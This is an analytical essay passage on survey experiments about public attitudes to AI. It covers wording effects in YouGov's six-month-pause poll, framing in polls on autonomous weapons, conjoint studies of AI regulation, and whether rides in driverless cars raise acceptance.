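Langer and colleagues also argue that the choice of term could decide whether a study replicates. People trusted an "algorithm" or "artificial intelligence" significantly less than a human manager to assign repairs, but the gap wasn't significant for a "robot" or a "computer program". This is weaker evidence than the direct comparisons between terms. Only about 45 people read each combination of name and job, so chance could easily make the gap significant for one term and leave it just short of significance for another.

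In an experiment described by Penn State, researchers varied the name for driverless cars in captions on promotional messages from companies that make them. "Self-driving cars" seemed to dampen people's excitement compared with "driverless" or "autonomous". Myrick, one of the researchers, thought "self-driving" might make the car sound like a "self", which some people find creepy.

Kassens-Noor, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous vs. Self-Driving Vehicles*, surveyed 963 Michigan residents about the two terms. Uncertain answers were more common for "autonomous", and worried answers were more common for "self-driving". People may express fewer worries about an "autonomous vehicle" partly because they are less sure what it is, so the result is not necessarily a reason for carmakers to prefer that term.

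### YouGov's test of a six-month pause

In spring 2023, more than 1,000 technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in developing certain large AI systems. On 3 April, YouGov (2023) told 20,810 American adults about the letter, quoted its warning of "profound risks to society and humanity", and asked whether they would support a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Of these adults, 69% supported a pause (41% strongly), 13% opposed it and 18% were unsure.

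The question gave only the signatories' side. To test whether this had inflated support, YouGov ran an experiment from 7 to 11 April with 1,000 adult citizens from its opt-in panel. It randomly gave each person one of three versions of the question. The third added that critics said the letter overstated the risks and threatened research that could bring enormous benefits.

| Version | Support | Oppose |
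|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 57% | 22% |
| With the letter and its warning (the original wording) | 61% | 19% |
| With the letter, its warning and the critics' reply | 60% | 20% |

YouGov concluded that wording seemed to have little effect, at least for the versions it tested, but the sample was too small to establish that. Each of the three versions had about 333 respondents, so the margin of error on a difference between two versions is about 7.5 points. Support was 4 points higher when the question included the letter and its warning, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a 3.5-point fall to an 11.5-point rise. The top of that range is about as large as the biggest effect of a counterargument in Krosnick and Schuman's experiments.

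Even if the letter had no effect, about three in ten such experiments would show a gap of 4 points or more. YouGov would have needed roughly 2,350 people per version for an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 4 points. Its first poll had 20,810 respondents, which was more than enough. If YouGov had divided them among the three versions, the margin of error on each difference would have been about 1.6 points.

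The experiment gives much better evidence about which side was ahead. Supporters of a pause outnumbered opponents by at least 35 points under all three wordings, a lead far too large for sampling error to explain, so the majority in favour did not depend on which wording was used.

Earlier questions in the survey may also have hidden an effect. Before the pause question, YouGov asked everyone about the end of humanity and nine things that might cause it, including nuclear weapons, pandemics and AI. Even people who got the shortest version had just been thinking about AI as a possible cause of extinction, so a warning of "profound risks" would have added little. The letter had also been in the news. An experiment that put the pause question first, at a time when the letter was out of the news, might find a larger effect.

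Support under the original wording fell from 69% in the first poll to 61% in the second, about a week apart. That is more than sampling error would readily explain, with a margin of about 5 points. The date, the earlier questions and the population had all changed slightly, and nobody can tell which of these mattered. The randomised comparison puts the effect of the one-sided wording at about 4 points. Comparing the first poll's 69% with the 57% for the question alone would have put it at 12.

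YouGov varied only the introduction to the question. Every version asked whether respondents supported or opposed a six-month pause on "some kinds" of AI development. None proposed a longer pause, specified which systems it would cover or mentioned anything respondents themselves might lose, so the experiment did not measure how those changes would affect support.

### Firm opinion or easy agreement

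Wording seems to affect people with strong opinions about as much as people with weak ones, so someone who gives the same answer to every wording doesn't necessarily have firm views. Krosnick and Schuman tested this by asking people, after each question, how strong, important or certain their opinion was. In 31 comparisons, the wording had more effect on people with weaker opinions in 15 cases and less effect in 16, about what chance would produce. In one forbid/allow experiment, for example, the gap between the two wordings was 17 points among people who were very certain of their view and 19 points among those who found the issue difficult.

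If wording affects strong and weak opinions about equally, answers that stay the same when the wording changes don't show that opinions are strong. But Frankovic describes some contrary evidence, from an experiment that CBS News and *The New York Times* repeated during the Iraq war. Early on, more Americans thought the war had been worth the cost when the question mentioned "removing Saddam Hussein from power" than when it mentioned "the result of the war". Later the difference shrank or disappeared, perhaps because people had made up their minds and the wording no longer influenced them. Wording effects could also shrink in polls about AI, so one found in 2018 or 2023 may not hold today.

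One of GovAI's experiments shows how answers can be stable without being well considered. Zhang and Dafoe asked whether automation and AI would create more jobs than they eliminate, and randomly specified a period of 10, 20 or 50 years, or no period. The average answers didn't differ detectably, and about a quarter of respondents said they didn't know. A person who had worked out a forecast would probably expect different things over 10 years and over 50, so many respondents were probably expressing a general feeling about technology and jobs.

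Support for a pause may be similar. Respondents give up nothing by supporting one, it sounds prudent, and they can imagine whatever "kinds" of AI they like least. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) reports that 67% of 1,509 American adults favoured a temporary pause on systems that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations are in place. The question said that "some experts" had proposed it. This result came two years after YouGov's, and could reflect either a lasting conviction or a continued willingness to go along with experts who recommend caution.

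Adding a middle option can help show how strongly people hold their opinions, because it was the only change in Krosnick and Schuman's study that affected people with weaker opinions more. When interviewers asked whether penalties for using marijuana should be stricter or less strict, adding the option "about the same as they are now" raised the share choosing the middle from 8% to 17% among people with strong feelings and from 15% to 38% among the rest. A pollster asking about a pause in AI development could offer a random half of the sample the answer "I don't mind either way". If support was 60% without that option and 55% with it, most supporters probably care about the pause. If support dropped to 35% with it, many supporters were only agreeing with something that sounded sensible.

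## Experiments that add an argument, a fact or a scenario

Framing means presenting an issue through a chosen argument, fact or scenario, before or within the question. YouGov's experiment on a six-month pause added to its question a short warning and a short reply, and neither detectably changed answers. Other researchers have added news articles, politicians' speeches and imagined wars, and some of these changed answers a great deal.

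A person who answers differently after a pollster adds an argument, a fact or a scenario hasn't always changed her mind. Suppose a pollster asks a farmer whether the government should allow driverless lorries on motorways, and she says no. The pollster then asks whether it should allow them if they crash half as often as human drivers, and she says yes. Her opinion is the same as before, because she had doubted that the lorries were safe and the second question told her to assume that they were.

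### Weapons that choose their own targets

Polls on autonomous weapons are the clearest case of this. For *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021), Ipsos described weapons that could pick and attack targets without human intervention, and asked 20,505 adults in 28 countries how they felt about their use in war. On average, 61% were opposed, 21% were in favour and the rest had no opinion. Opposition was highest in Sweden (76%). India was the only country with a majority in favour (56%), though the Indian sample was again unrepresentative. Two thirds of opponents said machines should not be allowed to kill.

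The question gave no reason for using such weapons, but it wasn't entirely neutral. It opened with a statement that the United Nations was reviewing their "strategic, legal and moral implications", which may have led some people to think something was wrong with the weapons.

The campaign that commissioned the poll wants a ban. Human Rights Watch, which co-founded the campaign, reports in *killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong* (2021) that 62% of respondents were opposed, or 75% of those with a firm opinion, and argues that political leaders should act on these concerns now.

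Opposition also seems to have grown. According to Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries* (2019), it was 56% in January 2017 and 61% in late 2018. Ipsos says it asked the same question each time, but Stop Killer Robots' *Global poll shows 61% oppose Killer Robots* says the 2018 version was slightly revised. The 2018 survey also added three countries. The rise is only 5 points, so these changes could explain at least part of it.

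In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, Horowitz (2016) tested how opinion changes when the question gives a reason for using autonomous weapons. When given no reason, 48% of his American respondents were opposed, 38% were in favour and 15% were unsure. He told other respondents to assume that the weapons would protect American troops, or that they would work better than the alternatives. In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, Horowitz (2016) reports that support rose significantly when he presented the weapons as more necessary. In The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, he says people's moral qualms go away once they hear that adversaries are already developing and deploying the technology.

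Horowitz concluded that it was too early to say that autonomous weapons offend the "public conscience". The phrase comes from the Martens clause, a provision in the laws of war that Human Rights Watch had cited when it called for a ban. The political scientist Charli Carpenter, whose 2013 survey had found that most Americans opposed the weapons, objected in *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016) that all of Horowitz's scenarios favoured them. None had the weapons malfunction or kill civilians. Carpenter also argued that conscience concerns what people think is right, so asking what they would accept to save their own troops does not measure it.

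Horowitz replied that he had left out such scenarios because Carpenter had already shown that people were opposed, and he wanted to know how far that opposition went. He expected scenarios in which the weapons did worse to increase opposition.

Carpenter is right that we learn little about conscience from the experiment. But I think the problem is that Horowitz treated the rise in support as a sign that opinion is malleable, when opinion may only be conditional.

 

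Someone who opposes the weapons unless they save soldiers' lives can truthfully give different answers to the two versions without changing her mind. In Carpenter's survey, most supporters said they wanted to protect their own forces, so Horowitz's scenario gave everyone the reason supporters already had. His result doesn't show that a politician could win over opponents, because a politician can't make voters assume that the weapons work.

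A newer survey suggests that people object less to other military uses of AI. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports on a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in nine countries. Each person rated six uses, which differed in whether they involved killing and in how much they left to the machine. Support was lower for uses that involved killing, and it fell as the machine made more of the decisions. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country, but the paper describes opinion on military AI overall as "conditionally permissive". A poll only about weapons that choose their own targets is therefore weak evidence of opinion on military AI in general.

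### Choosing between whole policies

Horowitz's scenarios each changed one or two things about a weapon. In a conjoint experiment, researchers vary several features of a policy at random, ask people to choose between two versions, and use many such choices to work out how much each feature matters.

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report an experiment run in seven countries in December 2025 with 14,239 people. Respondents chose between proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to either governments or technology companies, and applied either nationally or internationally. For example, a respondent might choose between international rules that governments enforce to promote innovation and national rules that companies enforce to promote safety. Before choosing, everyone read a balanced account of AI's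 benefits and risks in the area concerned, which was the workplace, policing or warfare.

People chose proposals that put safety first about 56% of the time, compared with 44% for those that put innovation first, a gap of 12 percentage points. The other two features had smaller effects of about 3 points each, in favour of governments and international rules.

The 12 points understate how often people chose safety when the two proposals had different objectives. If the features varied independently, both proposals had the same objective in about half of the pairs, so the objective couldn't affect those choices. For the overall figure to reach 56%, people must have chosen safety in about 62% of the remaining pairs. That is still well below the 77% and 80% of Americans who chose caution over speed in the Axios and Fox News polls, although Americans' preference for safety was among the strongest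 of the seven countries. People in the conjoint also had two other features to weigh, and anyone who clicked at random pulled the result towards 50%.

A conjoint experiment measures a feature's average effect on people's choices, which combines how many people care about the feature with how much they care. This result therefore also doesn't mean that 62% of people prefer safety. It would be the same if 24% always chose safety and everyone else tossed a coin.

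The preferences also varied by country.

| Country | Safety or innovation | Governments or companies | International or national |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Safety | Companies, slightly | International |
| China | No clear preference | Governments | National |
| Germany | Safety | Governments | International |
| India | Safety, modestly | No clear preference | International |
| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International |
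| United Kingdom | Safety | Governments | International |
| United States | Safety | Governments | No clear preference |

Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that current regulation is often out of step with what citizens want, especially in the United States. Their evidence is much stronger on safety than on the other two features. Respondents rated each proposal from 1 to 7, and even proposals with the less popular features averaged above the midpoint of 4. Many people therefore seem willing to accept regulation in any of these forms, and a government that chose a less popular one wouldn't necessarily be defying them. The proposals also didn't say what people would have to give up for more safety.

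### Good news and bad news about AI

A single sentence about AI in general has little effect on support for it. Bingaman and colleagues (2021) found that 59% of Americans supported developing AI after reading that it could make people safer and solve many of the world's problems, 55% after reading that it was dangerous and could end humanity, and 58% after reading neither.

Longer texts seem to have larger effects. In May 2024, American researchers gave people a mock news article of about 400 words on either the benefits or the risks of AI, then asked them to rate AI's likely impact on jobs, health care and other parts of life on a seven-point scale. Compared with people who had read only a definition of AI, those who read about the benefits gave ratings 0.40 points higher, and those who read about the risks gave ratings 0.80 points lower. The article on risks also raised the importance people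 gave to federal regulation, but by only 0.21 points, and the article on benefits had no detectable effect on it.

These effects may be somewhat misleading, because the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, and the comparison group had no article to read. The comparison group ended up with 1,330 people, and the two article groups with 829 and 877. If impatient people think differently about AI, removing them from only the article groups could account for some of the difference in answers.

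Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, found a similar contrast between beliefs and policy. They randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read a text on how AI can save energy, a text on how much energy it uses, or no text. Answers ran from −100 to 100.

| Question | Average with no text | Effect of positive text | Effect of negative text |
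|---|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on the environment | 8.5 | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies | 41.7 | −4.2 | +5.4 |

The negative text changed beliefs roughly five times as much as it changed support for regulation. The 5.4 figure is uncertain because it was statistically significant only in a test for a change in the direction Brodeur and colleagues had predicted. The smaller effect on regulation makes sense because people can want rules for AI companies for many reasons, and learning about electricity use affects only one of them.

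The positive text had a large effect on views of one policy, raising support for subsidising AI-enabled heating and cooling by 15.4 points. But that text was about saving energy in buildings, so it was a direct argument for the subsidy. It made almost no difference whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the message.

Someone who thinks worse of AI's environmental impact after reading that it uses a lot of electricity may simply have learned something. Reading any of the texts also made people rate their own knowledge of AI and the environment lower, by about 4 to 5 points out of 100, perhaps because they realised the subject was more complicated than they had thought. But each person read only one side, so an answer given just after reading about energy savings isn't necessarily better informed than one given before.

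### Whether warnings of extinction distract from present harms

Some critics argue that talk of AI wiping out humanity distracts people from harm AI already does, such as reproducing social biases and spreading misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people from the Prolific panel. Some participants saw five headlines and their opening lines about catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits, while a control group saw none.

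In the first experiment, with 3,000 Americans, headlines about catastrophe raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause one by 0.28 on a five-point scale. In the third, with 4,800 Americans, the rise was 0.25. People's rating of AI's capacity to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the 0.12 rise wasn't significant after correcting for the number of tests.

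One result does suggest that catastrophe headlines distract people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, the headlines lowered ratings of how serious those harms would be by 0.42 on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed significance after the correction. When Hoes and Gilardi asked again in the third experiment, the rating rose by 0.11, which could easily be chance. The published p-value implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.4, so a fall as large as the earlier one is unlikely, at least among Americans.

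Reading a few frightening headlines about extinction therefore probably doesn't stop people from worrying about bias. But ratings are a weak test of whether one risk distracts from another, because a person can rate every risk as serious, while a legislature has limited time to divide among them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open questions.

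### Definitions as frames

Pollsters often define AI before asking about it, and the definition can influence the answers. *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) reports tests by the FrameWorks Institute, an American nonprofit that advises campaigners on how to present issues. In a pilot, 250 people answered nine questions about AI, read one of five definitions and then answered the same questions again. All five definitions described AI as a way of finding patterns in large amounts of data. One added that AI does not have awareness or consciousness as humans do.

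After reading a definition, 21% said that their understanding of AI had changed. After reading the two most effective definitions, people focused less on AI as conscious and more on its use of data. But everyone read a definition, so the pilot can't separate the effect of reading one from the effect of answering the same questions twice. One question also asked whether AI is designed to search for patterns in data, something people had just read.

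FrameWorks Institute then ran three larger surveys, with a control group and 7,867 people in total, between July 2022 and March 2023. Agreement that AI doesn't need humans fell by about 4% after one message explaining how people design, test and use AI, and by about 6% after another. Agreement that biased AI causes harm rose by up to 7% after messages about biased data.

Some of these effects may be due to chance. FrameWorks Institute tested 32 messages in its surveys. If it compared each with the control group on five sets of questions, about 8 of the 160 comparisons would have looked significant even if no message worked. The institute also asked about support for policies, but the charts it uses to support its recommendations show only changes in beliefs about AI.

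The FrameWorks Institute recommends its definition partly because it calms fears that AI could threaten human existence, which the institute considers a misconception. Many AI researchers take that threat seriously, so a person who loses this fear after reading one sentence isn't necessarily better informed. The definition also doesn't mention that AI agents act, which is what matters most about them. Someone who had just read that AI finds patterns in data might worry less when asked about letting it make payments.

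### Hearing both sides, and asking again later

Voters usually hear from more than one side, and weeks can pass before they act on what they heard. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) examined both situations in a survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Some read one of three statements by an invented politician about how AI and automation would affect the economy, and the rest read nothing. The optimistic statement predicted new jobs and higher productivity, the pessimistic one fewer jobs and worse conditions, and the balanced one included both possibilities.

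Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition about AI and automation. The table shows by how many percentage points each statement changed these shares.

| Statement | Wants politicians to intervene | Gives job losses as a concern | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
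| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No significant change |

The pessimistic argument seems to have had less effect, but still some, when people heard the hopeful side too. But the balanced politician also promised policies both to promote AI and to protect workers, so people who agreed with either goal had a reason to want intervention.

The statements mainly affected people who started with the opposite view. The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among people who had been pessimistic about AI and jobs, while the other two raised concern about job losses mostly among optimists. This fits Zaller and Feldman's model, in which an argument adds little if the person would have thought of it anyway. It also looks more like people considering a point they had neglected than like a politician stirring up fears they already had. Still, the statements offered predictions, so people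 mostly learned from them that a politician might hold such a view.

These effects may be larger than a real speech would produce. Participants couldn't continue until they had correctly answered questions about the statement, and few voters study a speech that closely.

The effects also don't seem to have lasted. Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 people again about two months later and found no significant differences between the groups in demand for intervention or support for any specific policy. If these people were evenly divided among the four groups, the margin of error on a difference between two groups was about 5 points. The survey would probably have detected the pessimistic statement's effect if it had remained at 6.7 points, but could have missed it if it had faded to 3. In the meantime, Donald Trump had also won the US presidential election and Germany's government had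 collapsed, which gave people other things to think about. A campaign that repeated the message every week might have a more lasting effect than a statement people read once.

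## Whether experience with the technology raises acceptance

The car industry largely expects a ride in a driverless car to leave a more lasting impression than a statement read once in a survey. *Skepticism to Advocacy* (2024), a study of robotaxis by the market research firm JD Power, calls experience "a main driver of trust and acceptance". A spokesman for AAA, the American motoring association, thinks personal experience may make some fears "quickly subside". If they are right, companies can wait for today's unfavourable polls to improve as more people ride in the cars.

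People who make this argument often talk about familiarity, which can mean having heard of a technology, understanding how it works or having used it. Having heard of driverless cars has very little connection with accepting them. AAA found that 74% of drivers knew about robotaxis, but 53% would not choose to ride in one. Batur and Pendyala's *America Meets the Self-Driving Car* reports that 81% of 8,567 American adults surveyed in February and March 2026 knew that companies were offering driverless rides, while 25% would be comfortable riding alone in such a car. *How public interest and concerns about autonomous vehicles change over time*, which compares repeated travel surveys, finds that fewer people are now unfamiliar with the cars, but interest hasn't changed and concern has grown.

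Understanding the technology doesn't seem to raise acceptance much either. JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026) reports that 58% of American vehicle owners could correctly identify full automation, up from 43% in 2024. The firm's index of comfort and intention to buy was 39 out of 100 in both years.

Acceptance is higher among people who have used the technology. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, 40% of those who had ridden in a driverless car were extremely or very comfortable with the idea of riding in one, compared with 5% of those who had not (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*). In JD Power's 2024 study, 76% of robotaxi riders were confident in self-driving vehicles, compared with 20% of people nationally who had never ridden in one.

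### Why riders would trust the cars anyway

People who already trust driverless cars are more likely to ride in one. This self-selection can produce a large gap in acceptance between riders and non-riders even if riding doesn't change anyone's opinion.

Pew's figures make a good example. Suppose that 70 out of 1,000 adults would be very comfortable in a driverless car, that 20 of those 70 and 30 of the other 930 have tried one, and that the ride changed nobody's opinion. People who have tried one would still be more likely to be very comfortable (20 out of 50) than people who haven't (50 out of 950).

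| | Has ridden | Has not ridden | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very comfortable | 20 | 50 | 70 |
| Not very comfortable | 30 | 900 | 930 |
| Share very comfortable | 40% | 5% | 7% |

These invented numbers reproduce Pew's results, including the 5% of adults who had ridden and the 7% of all adults who would be very comfortable. But Pew would have got the same results if riders had started out like everyone else and riding had raised the share of them who were very comfortable from 5% to 40%. Giving every American a free ride would leave 7% very comfortable in the first case, but might raise the figure to about 40% in the second.

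Riders differ from other people in age and education. Batur and Pendyala found that 12.8% of adults aged 25 to 44 had ridden in a driverless car, compared with 1.1% of those aged 65 or over. Among people with graduate degrees, 18.1% had ridden in one, compared with 3.1% of those with some college or an associate degree. Education was also the strongest predictor of comfort, so some of the gap between riders and non-riders probably reflects differences that existed before the ride.

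An earlier survey, reported in JD Power's *Most Consumers Not Embracing Robotaxis in Their Community* (2023), suggests that both explanations are partly right. It covered 408 people in Phoenix and San Francisco who had ridden in a robotaxi or seen one. Among riders, 51% said they had trusted the technology highly before the ride and still did, 47% said they had gained trust, and 2% had lost it. The 47% figure is less certain because it relies on riders' memories of how they felt beforehand, and those who enjoyed the ride may exaggerate how nervous they had been.

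Nearly 60% of both riders and non-riders said that robotaxis drove no better than humans. That makes sense, since human drivers also complete almost every trip safely. One uneventful ride can calm a passenger, but it gives her almost no information about whether the car crashes less often than a human driver would.

### Cities with robotaxis

Comparing areas with and without robotaxis avoids a bias in comparing riders with non-riders, which is that riders choose to ride. Kothari, in *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis*, reports a survey of more than 3,000 American consumers. In areas served by Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, 52% thought robotaxis should be legal, compared with 34% elsewhere. About 30% of parents in Waymo areas would let their children ride in one, compared with 12% of other parents. But Waymo chose which cities to serve, including San Francisco,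 Austin and Los Angeles, and people there may have been more receptive to robotaxis before the cars arrived.

Changes within a city are better evidence. *Everybody loves Waymo* (2025), by the San Francisco advocacy group GrowSF, reports that support for autonomous vehicles in the city rose from 44% in 2023 to 67% in 2025. Strong opposition fell from 35% to 16%, according to GrowSF's *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025), which credits both familiarity and the cars' safety record. These polls cover residents in general, so the rise can't come merely from enthusiasts choosing to ride. A national change in mood doesn't readily explain it either, since JD Power's index rose only from 37 to 39 between 2023 and 2024 and then stayed there. But GrowSF also says that incidents in 2023, particularly with the company Cruise, had added to people's scepticism, so part of the rise may be a recovery from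 an unusually bad year.

Los Angeles is a less encouraging case for the industry. USC Schaeffer Center's *Rise of the Machines* (2026) reports a survey of 1,280 residents of Los Angeles County, where Waymo operates. Only 9% rated driverless cars as safe from accidents, the lowest figure for any form of transport. Uber and Lyft, with human drivers, got 12%, a difference that could be due to chance. Respondents rated driverless cars better on safety from harassment and crime. Among women, 21% considered driverless services safe in that respect, compared with 13% for services with a driver. Some women may therefore choose a driverless taxi without believing that it drives well.

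In a 2025 survey in Wuhan, China, where robotaxis are in regular service, over 70% of respondents agreed that the rides were comfortable and more than 65% felt reassured by them (*From Trial to Deployment*, 2025). But only 60% had used a robotaxi, so about one in ten or more called the rides comfortable without having taken one. The sample may also have included people who develop the cars.

### Owners of partly automated cars

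Far more people have used automatic braking or lane keeping than a robotaxi. In 2016, AAA compared American drivers whose cars had such features with those whose cars didn't (Automotive Fleet, *75% of U.S. Drivers Fear Self-Driving Cars*, 2016).

| Feature | Owners who trust it | Non-owners who trust it |
|---|---|---|
| Lane-departure warning or lane keeping | 84% | 50% |
| Adaptive cruise control | 73% | 47% |
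| Automatic emergency braking | 71% | 44% |

AAA concluded that gradual experience with these features could ease fears of self-driving cars. Self-selection is a problem here too, because drivers who trust a feature are more likely to pay for it. It may be a smaller problem than with robotaxis, since some people have lane keeping only because it came with the car they wanted.

The bigger weakness in AAA's argument is that it generalizes from one technology to another. A driver can trust her car to brake in an emergency because she does the rest of the driving herself. Saravanos found that experience with driver assistance only weakly predicted whether people intended to use cars that drive themselves under set conditions. JD Power still calls lower-level automation "a critical pathway" to acceptance, but the 17-country data offer little support for this.

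### Measuring people before and after a ride

Researchers can remove the effect of existing differences between riders and non-riders by questioning the same people before and after a ride. *Acceptance and Trust* (2023) describes 31 drivers who tried an automated car in real traffic. After the drive, their average trust score rose from 4.84 to 6.12, and mistrust fell from 2.55 to 2.03. The published test statistic implies a 95% interval of about 0.9 to 1.7 points for the rise in trust, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. Feys, Rombaut and Vanhaverbeke (2021) also found that attitudes improved among 27 people who took a test ride on a public road. The car could steer and control its speed but was only partly automated.

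These trials are the best evidence that a ride changes minds, but they have limits. Participants had agreed to take part, and people who would never get into such a car may react differently. Participants may also want to please the researchers, and a higher score right after the ride may not last. In *The effect of ride experience on changing opinions toward autonomous vehicle safety*, Shi, Wang and colleagues found that age, income, commuting time and previous experience helped to predict whose opinion changed after a successful ride. A ride that goes wrong could make opinions worse.

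Even a trial aimed at an overlooked group can attract unrepresentative members of that group. In *Autonomous Shuttle Operating on Highways and Gravel Roads in Rural America*, 84% of the 85 participants, all aged 65 or over, had a college or graduate degree. Larger public trials can help. In *Dataset on passenger acceptance during autonomous ferry public trials*, Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024) collected 884 pairs of questionnaires, completed before and after trips on a driverless ferry in Trondheim, Norway, although these passengers had also chosen to board.

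A lottery would solve most of these problems. Suppose a researcher draws a random sample of a city's residents, offers free rides to a random half and surveys everyone three months later. She compares everyone who got the offer, including those who turned it down, with everyone who didn't. If 26% of the first group and 20% of the second are comfortable with driverless cars, the offer raised comfort by 6 points. If 40% of the first group took the ride and nobody in the second group rode, riding raised comfort among those who accepted by 6 ÷ 0.4 = 15 points, assuming that the offer alone changed nobody's mind. The researcher still can't tell how riding would affect those who refused, but she knows how many refused.

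Where a lottery is impractical, researchers could survey the same residents before and after a robotaxi service opens, and also survey residents of a similar city without one at both times. Comparing the change in opinion in the two cities would cancel out lasting differences between them and any change that affected both, though a local crash could still distort the result.

### Familiarity with AI in cars, surgery and weapons

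Experience with one kind of AI may also affect attitudes to others. For *Adopting AI* (2023), Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues surveyed 1,000 Americans in 2018 and another 1,000 in 2020 about autonomous vehicles, surgery, weapons and cyber defence. In 2020 they scored each person's familiarity with AI from 0 to 5, giving points for using AI at home or at work, for recognising that they used algorithms to choose films or music, and for answering two questions about AI correctly.

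High familiarity, compared with low, was associated with 9% more support for autonomous vehicles, 10% more for surgery and 6% more for cyber defence, after controlling for traits such as age and education. The overall familiarity score was not significantly associated with support for weapons. Only 46 of the 1,000 people scored 4 or 5, so these estimates are based on few people with high familiarity.

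Use of AI accounted for most of the pattern. Correct answers to the knowledge questions were not significantly linked to support for any of the four technologies, though Horowitz and colleagues think the questions may have been too hard. People who used AI at home or at work were also more supportive of autonomous weapons, although the overall score showed no such link. People don't use autonomous weapons in daily life, so this probably reflects a general openness to AI.

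The paper, subtitled *How Familiarity Breeds Both Trust and Contempt*, offers weaker evidence for contempt than for trust. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that people resist handing over tasks they are used to doing themselves. Respondents with a driving licence supported autonomous vehicles slightly less than those without one (2.37 against 2.52 on a four-point scale), but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

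They found more evidence for the reverse idea, that people used to being driven by others will find it easier to let a machine drive. Among those who had never used a ride-hailing app before the pandemic, 42% supported autonomous vehicles, compared with 63% of those who had used one a few times a year. But support was about the same among weekly users (64%). If being driven by strangers made people more open to driverless cars, support should have kept rising with use. The pattern better fits the explanation that ride-hailing customers already differed from other people, although their willingness to ride in an autonomous vehicle themselves did rise with use.

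### Knowing AI better and liking it less

Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, found that people who know less about AI tend to be more receptive to it. They argue that AI seems more magical to people who don't understand it. The finding casts some doubt on the claim by AAA's engineering director that education is "the key" to overcoming drivers' hesitation, though results for chatbots may not apply to cars' braking systems.

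The finding is compatible with that of Horowitz and colleagues, because people can use AI often without learning much about it. In the survey Rutgers University published in 2026, 82% of daily users said they understood the basics of AI, compared with 59% of all adults. But when asked whether each of 12 statements about AI was accurate, daily users got 49% right and all adults 48%. Guessing would give about 50% if everyone had to choose an answer. When people rate their own understanding of AI in polls, their answers may therefore mostly reflect how often they use it or how confident they are.

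National trends don't suggest that people become more accepting of AI as they learn more about it. Gallup found that the share of Americans who called themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% in 2024 to 70% in 2026. In the last year of that period, attitudes became more negative, most of all among adults under 30. The share of these younger adults who trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20%, while the share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62% to 75%. The share who said AI does more harm than good also rose.

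Gallup's results don't establish that learning about AI puts people off. Among all adults, trust in businesses' use of AI fell from 31% to 27% in 2026, but both trust and self-rated knowledge were still higher than in 2024. The totals also don't show whether the people who learned more were the ones who became gloomier. They do show that thinking better of AI's abilities doesn't necessarily mean welcoming it. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of Americans who said that AI drives worse than people fell by 7 points, while the share who expected job losses grew. These views can go together, because a machine that drives well is a greater threat to a taxi driver's job.

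Daily use doesn't reassure people much either. In the Rutgers survey, 48% of daily users were worried about AI, compared with 50% of all adults. Daily users made up 27% of the sample, so about 51% of everyone else must have been worried. The small gap is more striking because one would expect people who worry about AI to avoid it. But many people can't easily avoid it, as 31% of employed adults said their job required them to use AI.

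The share of Americans who had used a major AI tool rose from 50% to 72% between late 2024 and summer 2026, while confidence in AI to act in the public interest stayed at 46%. If trying a tool raised a person's chance of being confident by 20 points, the new users would have raised overall confidence by about 4 points. Bad news about AI could have cancelled that out, so the flat figure doesn't prove that use has no effect. But it suggests that growing use alone is unlikely to win the public over.

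### Which attitudes follow use

The industry's expectation that experience raises acceptance holds best for willingness to ride in a driverless car. Passengers can quickly find out whether the ride feels safe, and the before-and-after trials suggest that many trust the cars more afterwards. But trust still depends on what the car is used for. In JD Power's 2026 survey, 54% of respondents had high trust in self-driving vehicles for picking up food, but only 31% did for transporting children.

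People who have used the technology accept it more, but they are no more likely to want fewer rules. The TBD National Center, which ran the survey reported by Batur and Pendyala, found that people who had ridden in a driverless car were about three times as likely as others to support public investment in the technology. Riders and non-riders were equally likely to want manual control in an emergency and a say for communities in how transport uses AI, and about three quarters of all respondents wanted each. A robotaxi company can therefore cite its passengers as evidence that people like the service, but not that they want it unregulated.

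Smooth trips in a driverless car don't answer objections unrelated to the ride, such as concern about drivers losing their jobs. In a national survey described by UC San Diego, educated people who knew about the technology were keen to use driverless cars but still worried about the economic effects. About 85% of all respondents expected job losses among drivers and delivery workers.

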